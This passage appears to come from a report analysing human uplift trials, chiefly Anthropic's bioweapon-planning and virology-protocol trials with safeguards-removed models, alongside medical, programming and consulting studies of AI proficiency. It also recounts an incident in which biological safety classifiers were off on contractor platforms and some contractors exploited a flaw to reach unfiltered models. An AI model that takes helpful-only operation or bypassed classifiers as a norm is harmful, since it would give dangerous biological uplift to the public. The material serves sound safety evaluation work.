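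Hindsight is a more serious problem. Rodriguez and colleagues knew the trial's result before they decided which step to examine and how to recode it. Anyone who searches tens of thousands of prompts for bad advice will find some, and a search of the notebooks for clumsy bench work would probably find that too.

Nine days before the analysis appeared, Nelly Mak, who co-wrote it, published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* with Jia and Bostock. They argued that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection against misuse. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down. They think people can learn the basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The later analysis attributes much of the trial's low success rate to problems at the computer rather than at the bench.

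Even so, the analysis may well be right. The team had good reasons for choosing the step it did, and a notebook is clearly a better guide to what someone used than a request form. Active Site's controls also lend some support to the view of Jia and colleagues, since more than half of them grew human cells without a model or a teacher.

A new trial could test the explanation properly if the researchers fixed their coding rules in advance and applied them to both groups. If bad advice about the pieces held people back in 2025, many more people in an AI group with 2026 models should choose the right pieces, and many more should finish. If they choose the right pieces and still don't finish, bench skill was the bigger obstacle.

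## Anthropic's trials with safeguards removed

Active Site's novices worked with harmless materials, so the models had little reason to refuse them. An attacker would ask for help that the public version of a model is built to withhold, and a trial of that version may mostly measure its refusals. Since 2025, Anthropic has avoided this problem by giving participants versions of Claude with the safeguards removed. Its trials are small, and it describes each in a page or two of a system card. But it has used similar tasks for one model after another, so readers can compare the results and ask how much of the change came from the model.

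Few developers publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers. It lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, although OpenAI and Meta had published theirs the year before.

### The 2025 planning trials

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose because the internet is the most accessible alternative to a model. One AI group also had Claude Opus 4 and another had Claude Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. Both AI groups could use Claude's research tools, its "extended thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and any other software, but they received no guidance on how to use these tools. Deloitte,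 a consultancy, graded the plans.

The controls averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Uplift, in the sense used here, was 17 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and 38 points for Opus 4. The gap between the two models may be partly because the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished model.

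Anthropic divided the AI group's score by the control group's instead of subtracting, which gives an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. It considered anything up to 2.8× acceptable and 5× or more a significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4×, and no model could have reached 5× in this trial. (Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a difference of 80 points.) The relevant limit was therefore 2.8×, which corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score.

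Seven points is well within the uncertainty of a trial this small. Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 points for both the control score and the Opus 4 score, without explaining what the margin represents. If it is the standard deviation among about nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval is even wider. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the risk, and released it with stronger safeguards. That seems sensible, since the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8×.

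Anthropic didn't report how good the contractors were at using AI or compare them with a group trained to use it. The 38 points therefore measure the uplift the contractors realized, and the available uplift may have been larger.

### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic's later trials used a harder task and better-qualified people. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Scientists had already published a method, so the task was mainly to find, combine and correctly adapt existing knowledge.

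Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each covering an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. A protocol can therefore earn most of the points and still be useless. Even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of demanding laboratory work, which this trial didn't test.

Participants with Mythos Preview used a helpful-only version of the model. It was made from an earlier snapshot because human trials take longer than automated tests. Anthropic compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had similar abilities in the relevant areas. Anthropic also had the model attempt the task by itself five times.

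| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview in agent runs | 5 | – | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet, and the earlier trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic showed the controls' results only in a chart. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card, the controls scored an average of 0.27 and the agent runs 0.68, which would be about 26 and 65 of the 96 points. Anthropic itself says the biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the controls. It also says they did better "on average" than the biologists with Opus 4.6, but doesn't call that difference significant.

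The model reduced the number of critical failures, but no participant wrote a complete protocol, and none of the protocols would have worked as written. The best one from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 group, and all but two participants wrote protocols with at least four.

Whether 4.3 failures counts as a warning sign depends on which of Anthropic's standards one applies. For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered in advance that an average below 4.5 failures, or a score more than double the controls', would be an important signal of increasing capability. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met that standard. By April 2026, the threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8. There is a good argument for the stricter threshold, because one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, and Anthropic had warned that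 it might revise the threshold. But anyone who looks only at whether each model passed would miss that Mythos Preview met the standard Anthropic had set for its predecessor.

The small control group is a weakness, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it assigned people to the groups. If it recruited the groups at different times, they may have differed in ability or in how well they used AI.

### Four days or three

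Biologists with Opus 4.5 made one fewer critical failure on average than those with the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse at this task. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three, and Anthropic warns that some differences may come from trial conditions.

An extra day might matter even when the working hours are the same, because people could rest, reconsider a plan overnight or notice a mistake the next morning. But the groups also had different people in them, and with ten in each, a difference of one failure could easily be chance, so the trial can't show that the extra day was the reason. A reader who knew only the model names and the averages might wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 was the weaker model.

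The same problem affects the comparison with Mythos Preview. Its users had 2.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.6 group but only 1.3 fewer than the Opus 4.5 group, so the improvement looks nearly twice as large against Opus 4.6. That comparison is fairer because the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups both had three days.

An earlier pair of results shows how much time can do for people without a model. The trial of Opus 4 allowed two days, half as long as the trial of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic noted that the controls in the longer trial scored higher. It published the AI groups' scores and the ratios, from which the controls' scores can be worked out:

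| Trial | Days allowed | AI group's score | Ratio to controls | Implied control score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The ratio rose only slightly between the two trials, while the difference rose by about half. If Anthropic had reused the two-day controls for the four-day trial, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of about 2.4×, well over the 2× threshold. Part of that would have come from the two extra days rather than from the model, so Anthropic was right to compare each AI group with controls who had the same amount of time.

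Matching the controls doesn't fully solve the problem, because time can change uplift as well as the baseline. With two extra days, someone with a model can question its answers and have it revise the protocol, while someone without one can read more papers. So the larger difference in the four-day trial may come from a better model, more time to use it, or both.

### Why Anthropic added agent runs

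When biologists with a model write a protocol full of fatal errors, the cause may be the model's lack of knowledge, the way the biologists used it, or the limits of a chat window with web search. Anthropic added the five agent runs to test whether more tools, and software that lets the model work through many steps unaided, would close the gaps it had seen in trials with people.

In each run, the model might search the literature, use specialist software, revise its draft and submit a protocol. If the runs had produced far better protocols than the biologists did, that would have been strong evidence that the biologists were wasting much of the model's ability, while far worse protocols would have meant that the biologists' knowledge was contributing a lot.

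The runs had 4.0 failures and the biologists had 4.3, which is close to a tie. The biologists don't seem to have held the model back much, unlike the novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, who scored below the best model alone on some tests. But they don't seem to have added much either. Even with PhDs in biology, they apparently didn't catch most of the model's critical errors, at least in a specialised area that may not have been their own.

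However, the runs in this comparison both removed the biologist and added tools. The biologists may have improved the protocols about as much as the extra tools did, in which case biologists with those tools might have done better than either group. Or neither the biologists nor the extra tools may have made much difference. To tell these possibilities apart, Anthropic would have needed to test biologists with the wider set of tools, or the model without a biologist and with only the ordinary tools.

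For its automated tests, Anthropic studied the model's failures and repeatedly rewrote the prompts to address them. If it prepared the agent runs in the same way, they show what the model can do when experts in elicitation set it up, and a novice who gave an ordinary agent the same task in one sentence might get much worse results.

Even so, a novice would not have needed to supply any of the biology. If the runs are a fair guide, someone with no scientific training but a well-configured agent could get a written protocol about as good as one a typical PhD biologist would produce with the same model. That would be a large uplift over what a novice could write alone, although on this task the protocol would still contain several errors that would make it fail.

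### How much five runs can settle

The order of the two averages means very little, because two more critical failures in total across the five runs would have raised the runs' average to 4.4 and put the biologists ahead.

Anthropic reports that the runs had between three and five failures each and averaged 4.0, so the five results were either 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 or 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run average is about 3.1 to 4.9 in the first case and 2.8 to 5.2 in the second. The runs are therefore consistent with a model that makes one fewer fatal error than the biologists did, or one that makes slightly more.

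The interval is still narrow enough that an average of 1.8, Anthropic's bar for a notable result, falls well outside it. The Opus 4.6 group's 6.6 does too, though that comparison involves a different model. It seems reasonable to conclude that this version of Mythos Preview, set up in this way, could not reliably write a working protocol.

The individual runs are slightly more favourable to the model than the averages. All five fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview, so each run was at least about as good as the middle of that group, and roughly two biologists beat every run. If runs and biologists were equally good, all five runs would land in the upper half about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model alone was better than the typical participant. The biologists who beat every run either added something to the model's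 work or had better luck.

All five runs presumably used much the same prompts and tools, so the spread among them shows only how much the model's work varies from one attempt to the next. Even another hundred runs of the same setup wouldn't show whether a different set of tools would have removed two or three of the errors.

### Experts in AI join the teams

Ten other biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic reports that graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed. Some participants proposed ideas that couldn't work, and the model elaborated on them without objecting. Experts in the field who tested the model consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios.

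Getting answers was only part of the biologists' difficulty. A model that develops whatever idea it receives is more useful to someone who starts with a good one. Several of the experts also thought that Mythos Preview helped most in the areas where they knew least, but one pointed out that people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Users could therefore perceive the most uplift in the areas where they are least able to judge it.

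For the next generation of models, Anthropic put people with AI expertise on some of the teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a "power-user" of language models. Their scenario task was like the one for Mythos Preview. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but all five plans had critical gaps. The model had changed as well as the teams, so the results can't show what the power-users contributed.

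A separate chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for those with the model but gives no scores for either group. It also reports that the model performed better on scientific tasks when users had more scientific expertise and when more effort went into elicitation.

In a defensive exercise, six PhD biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were microbiologists without that background. Two of the microbiologists' teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

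Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. It may have, but with six teams the ranking is weak evidence. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take both of the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had both the model and an AI expert, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done with the model alone. No team did the task without AI, so the estimate of 40 to 95 days is the graders' judgement.

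Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored marginally higher, partly because they noticed technical details that the model hadn't flagged. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Although the order reversed, both exercises fit the idea that generalists with a good model and skilled help come close to specialists. None of the human-run evaluations Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 compared people who had the model with people who didn't, so they don't measure uplift the way the virology trial did.

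In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work from a model takes substantial expertise in both the science and the model, and often several rounds of revision. Its testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward. Scientific knowledge seems to help here mainly by making users harder to mislead.

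It is less clear that more scientific detail in the instructions helps. RAND found in 2026 that prompts with more biological detail did not reliably improve AI agents' performance. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's view, since a prompt is written before the work starts, whereas an expert supervisor can step in when something goes wrong. But it is a reason not to assume that an expert could close the remaining gap just by writing the agent a better prompt.

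Removing the safeguards may also weaken the model. Anthropic suspects that poor calibration and some other weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version its testers used, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in its assessment. If that version reasons a little less well than the finished product, a trial meant to find the upper limit of the model's contribution could underestimate it.

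### Token and time budgets

Researchers usually also limit the hours an agent can work, the tokens it can read and write, or both, because it could otherwise go on searching and revising for days. These limits are part of the configuration, as the number of days is for a human participant.

Anthropic's account of the five virology runs doesn't give a limit of either kind, so the near-tie is between 16 hours of a biologist's time and an unknown amount of work by the model. If the runs were short, the model might have beaten the biologists with more time, but if they were already very long, more time might have added little.

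Anthropic did publish the limits for a related automated test, which it ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model uses measurements of some RNA sequences to predict the measurements for others and to design new sequences that should score well. Dyno had already given the test to 57 people with strong skills in machine learning and biology, and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. For each of its eight attempts, the model had two hours of tool use, a powerful processor and one million tokens.

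Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations argued that this budget may have been too small. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, pricing a million tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They recommended that Anthropic give the model a larger budget, publish how its score changes with the budget, or justify the present limit.

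Cost is an awkward way to compare a person with a model, since a test isn't unfair to the model just because running it costs less than paying a person. The criticism's more important point is that models often do better on hard tasks with a larger token budget, so a score at one million tokens may be some way below what the model can do. An attacker who thought another $500 of tokens would help could buy them.

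Anthropic has some evidence on this from a second version of the test, in which the model had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the model had both a larger budget and examples to learn from, it's unclear which of them helped. Running the test again with the larger budget but without the reports would separate their effects.

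How much the budget limit matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of the human participants on the prediction part, and a larger budget is unlikely to overturn that. But the model's average had not passed the best human's score, which was Anthropic's higher benchmark, and a small budget could be the reason.

A budget can also be used for more attempts instead of longer ones. On a set of creative biology questions in 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 0.45. When Anthropic made 30 attempts at each question and counted only the best, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic treated the average as the better guide to risk, because an attacker would find it hard to verify which of the 30 answers was correct. That is a good reason to be cautious about best-of-many scores on tasks like writing a protocol, but it is less persuasive when software can check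 the answer or the user has enough expertise to recognise a good one.

### The risk of giving people unfiltered models

A trial with a helpful-only model gives its participants what the safeguards are supposed to keep from the public. Twelve biologists working for 16 hours are easy enough to supervise, but a trial closer to a real attack, with more people working from home for several months, would be much harder to control. In 2024, OpenAI handled this by restricting its research model to vetted experts at a guarded site, which is safer but limits who can take part and for how long.

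An incident outside the trials gave such access to a larger group. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological safety classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, but many of those companies had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic technical skills.

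The incident is relevant because, as in the uplift trials, Anthropic decided to let people outside the company use a model without all of its protections, and it didn't notice for 11 months what that decision had exposed. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations for review. The contractors were not participants in the uplift trials, and their conversations are not evidence about uplift. The missing filter also doesn't mean that they had helpful-only models.

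Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

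That is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided that the automated search didn't miss much. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example testing the models for dangerous behaviour. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

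The 2025 planning trial also recruited participants through outside companies, Sepal AI and Mercor. Nothing in the account of the disclosure connects either company to the incidents. But the trial also needed reliable screening, because someone who wanted an unfiltered model would have a good reason to volunteer for a study that provided one.

Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing tasks that a model has no reason to refuse. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise required much of the same scientific skill as a harmful project, and the teams in June 2026 could use the final version of Mythos 5 because refusals weren't a problem. But a defensive task may leave out the parts of an attack where an unfiltered model would make the most difference.

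## Trials in medicine, programming and consulting that bear on user skill

The misuse trials described so far are too small to show how much AI proficiency matters, and none compared people trained to use a model with similar people who weren't. Researchers who study harmless work can recruit hundreds of people, and several have randomly assigned the training, which is the most direct way to find out whether it helps.

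### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of someone with a medical problem. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and decide what kind of care the person needed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

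| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Access to models gave people no uplift over the control group on either measure. But if they had pasted in the whole description and copied the model's answer, they could have expected to name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, roughly 60 percentage points more often than they did.

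Many participants told the models only some of the symptoms. The models' responses usually included a relevant condition at some point, but often alongside wrong ones, and participants frequently left the right one out of their final answer. Better prompting would help with the missing symptoms, but it would do less to help participants recognise the right answer when they saw it.

Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in place of people, but the simulations did not predict how real participants would fail. This is a reason to be careful about using one model to play a confused novice when testing another.

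Nobody in this trial received training, so the 60 points are roughly the most that better use of the models could have added, and training might have added only a few of them. The participants were also describing someone else's invented illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Doctors with and without training

Medical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough for doctors to use AI well. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 and the usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, and doctors with only the usual sources had 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

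Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors had prompted the model badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. As the review points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

A later trial in Pakistan had a far better result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that researchers trained licensed doctors to use language models, then tested them between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, a university whose researchers worked on the trial, the 58 participants had 20 hours of training, including in how to recognise when the AI was wrong. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those using ordinary online resources.

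The two trials don't show whether the training explains why uplift was 28 points in Pakistan and 2 in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Everyone in Pakistan took the course, so, as in Active Site's trial, no group had the model without the training. The Pakistan trial also used a newer model, and its control group scored 43%, which left far more room for improvement than the 74% in the earlier trial. The trained doctors' 71% with the model was below what the earlier doctors scored without one, but the two trials used different sets of cases, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

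Changing the tool may partly substitute for training the user. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems, some with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

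This arrangement depends less on the user's skill. The AI produces a complete opinion without the clinician having to think of the right question, and the summary points out disagreements, which makes them hard to overlook. The clinicians still didn't beat the AI working alone, but they came much closer than the doctors with an ordinary chatbot had. If that difference is real, some of what looks like poor AI proficiency in a trial with a plain chat window is caused by the interface.

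### METR's trial with experienced programmers

People can also do worse with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects they used in the trial. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, and METR measured

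change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed, after adjusting for how hard each task looked beforehand. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

Nearly all of the programmers (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI-equipped code editor that most of them used in the trial. METR gave them a basic live training session. Staff checked that each programmer could prompt Cursor to change files in their own project, accept the changes and go back to an earlier version, and gave occasional feedback afterwards. This was enough to operate the editor, but it may not have taught them when to stop asking the AI and write the code themselves.

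### Did inexperience cause the slowdown?

In a trial by Becker and colleagues, only a quarter of the 16 programmers were faster with AI. The only programmer they had recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, an AI code editor, was about 25% faster. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks learning to get a real benefit from these tools takes much longer than most people expect.

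After publication, however, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. That programmer was slower with AI, and including their tasks lowers the estimated speedup for the over-50-hours group from about 25% to roughly zero.

The trial's other evidence also counts against Willison's theory, at least over short periods. Programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Leaving out each person's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight, made little difference, and participants showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of using Cursor. METR's researchers also thought the participants used Cursor about as well as the researchers did.

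These results don't rule out a benefit from several hundred hours of practice. METR randomized the tasks, so the average slowdown doesn't depend on who had used Cursor before. But it did not randomize experience, and comparing seven people who had used Cursor with nine who hadn't gives only weak evidence about the effect of experience. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that programmers with much more Cursor experience might have been faster.

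Hours of use may also be a poor measure of skill. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls often losing the time that AI saved by looking at social media while it worked and long after it had finished, though they were more careful during the trial. They had learned only two days before writing that Cursor could ring a bell when it was done. They had also repeatedly corrected the same small faults in the AI's code, many of which a saved instruction could have prevented. Someone can use a tool for months without discovering such things, which a trainer could point out in five minutes.

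A better-supported explanation for the slowdown is that the programmers already knew their projects very well. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and reviewing and cleaning up its work took about 9% of their time on AI tasks. Much of what they knew about the code wasn't written down, so the AI couldn't use it. They often found AI valuable on unfamiliar work. One estimated that a task involving a feature they had never used would have taken three more hours without AI.

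A biology novice is nearly always doing unfamiliar work, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how much AI would help one. The programmers' mistaken impressions are more relevant. People usually learn a tool by noticing what works, but these programmers finished the trial believing that AI had helped them, when on average it had slowed them down. Someone who believes AI is helping has no reason to change how they work.

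### METR's 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
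| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers seem to have gone from being slowed down by AI to being sped up by it. Practice could have contributed, but the models and tools improved over the same months, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The difference between the returning programmers (−18%) and the new recruits (−4%) also doesn't establish that the returning programmers gained from their extra experience. The new recruits came from a more varied set of projects and had their own levels of experience, and with only ten people in the returning group, the intervals overlap almost completely.

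METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. And when people ran several agents at once, it was hard to measure how long each task took.

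METR concludes that the real speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and in a progress report it describes the acceleration from recent models as material. Technical workers gave much higher estimates in a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, with a median speedup of three times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

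The recruitment problem could easily affect misuse trials. Someone who relies on AI every day has good reason to avoid a study that gives them an even chance of spending eight weeks without it. If such people stay away, the AI group will be less proficient at using AI than the population it comes from, and the trial will underestimate what proficient people could do. Misuse trials usually randomize people rather than tasks, which METR notes makes this kind of selection worse.

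### Consultants with an overview of prompting

The clearest test of a short course is a 2023 experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. The two AI groups had the same model and the same task, so any difference between them beyond chance was due to the overview.

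About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe and plan its launch, which GPT-4 was good at. The others had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that the financial data pointed to the wrong brand, and consultants could find the right one only by reading some interview notes carefully. GPT-4 got it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

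| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand task: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: how coherent the argument was, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task: average minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe task, the overview raised the gain from 1.31 points to 1.48. This increase was statistically significant (p between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the analysis) but far smaller than the gain from the model alone. When three shoe-design experts regraded the answers, the overview's advantage was slightly smaller and borderline significant.

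On the brand task, consultants with the overview did 10.6 points worse than those who had GPT-4 and no instruction. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 8% to 10% of the time, so this difference is less certain than the harm from GPT-4 itself. Still, there is no sign that the overview protected anyone.

This is surprising given what the overview contained. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, describes a session of about 30 minutes. The consultants learned good practice, saw an example and then tried GPT-4 on a problem they had just solved without it. Those about to do the brand task also saw an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and were warned not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem.

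Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The trained group finished about five minutes sooner than the untrained group, a statistically significant difference that is consistent with overconfidence. But nobody measured their confidence, and they may have been quicker because they had just practised.

The warning was obviously weak because it was general. A user who knows that GPT-4 sometimes reasons badly still doesn't know whether it has done so in a given answer. Its wrong answers came with good arguments, and many consultants told the researchers they had found its reasoning very convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the AI groups' recommendations as more coherent, including the incorrect ones.

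Trusting the model hurt the consultants so much because they were good at this work without AI, when 84.5% of them got the right answer. The biology novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial were rarely right without models, so accepting a model's answer would rarely have meant giving up a correct one. A course that made people trust a model more would probably have hurt the consultants and helped those novices.

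### Newer trials of training

Several researchers have since run randomized trials of training with newer tools, mostly in education. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. In that trial, 164 law students took an exam that asked them to spot the legal issues in a set of facts. Some had no AI, some could choose to use a language model, and some had that choice plus about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than those who had access but no training (p = 0.027).

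The extra users are very unlikely to account for the whole improvement. If the training had worked only by persuading another 15% of students to use the model, each of them would have had to gain 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. More likely, the training also improved the work of students who would have used the model anyway, or taught something useful about the exam. The true effect may also be much smaller than 0.27, since the study is small and the estimate only moderately precise. Most of the trained students still didn't use the model, which would be a serious problem in a trial meant to find the model's maximum effect.

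Training can change how people write prompts without changing much else. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of guidelines for people with little experience of AI. Participants wrote clearer and more structured prompts after training, but the three sets did not differ significantly in their effects. If that holds more widely, using some prompting method matters more than which one is used. The guidelines did not cover misinformation or over-reliance, the subjects on which the consultants' warning had failed.

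Telling people exactly how to work with an AI can make their work worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Pairs who were required to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who could work however they liked. One reason is that the procedure was hard to follow. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified, 77 couldn't get a call working with their partner, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 did what the procedure required.

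In a second task, employees worked alone after training that either covered Copilot's features or encouraged them to treat it as a "thought partner" and go back and forth with it. Those with the "thought partner" training wrote better documents, but only at the top of the range, so it may have helped mainly people who were already doing well. Both findings are shaky because all the employees with the set procedure and the "thought partner" training came in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, and because the language model that graded the documents was sensitive to their length.

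Hardly any of these trials can show whether the effects of training last. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) retested programming students about six weeks after brief instruction in prompting, but the retest was on paper and without AI. A larger Swiss trial, *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), gives school-leavers a short course and is following them as they apply for apprenticeships, but it runs until the end of 2028.

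### Onboarding before a misuse trial

These results don't support any particular number of hours of training. Ten minutes helped law students, 30 minutes helped consultants with one task and possibly hurt their performance on another, and the 20-hour course in Pakistan had no untrained group to compare with. None of the trials compared a short course with a long one. The four hours that Active Site's participants received could therefore have been too little, or more than they needed. Researchers could keep training people until they can do specific things unaided, as METR did with Cursor, instead of choosing a length in advance.

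Participants in a misuse trial should learn much more than how to write prompts. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines skill with AI as forming precise requests, checking the answers and improving them over several rounds. Bean and colleagues' results suggest also teaching the more basic habit of giving the model all the information available, including details that seem unimportant. Participants should also learn what the tools can do, so that nobody spends eight weeks unaware that they can upload a photograph.

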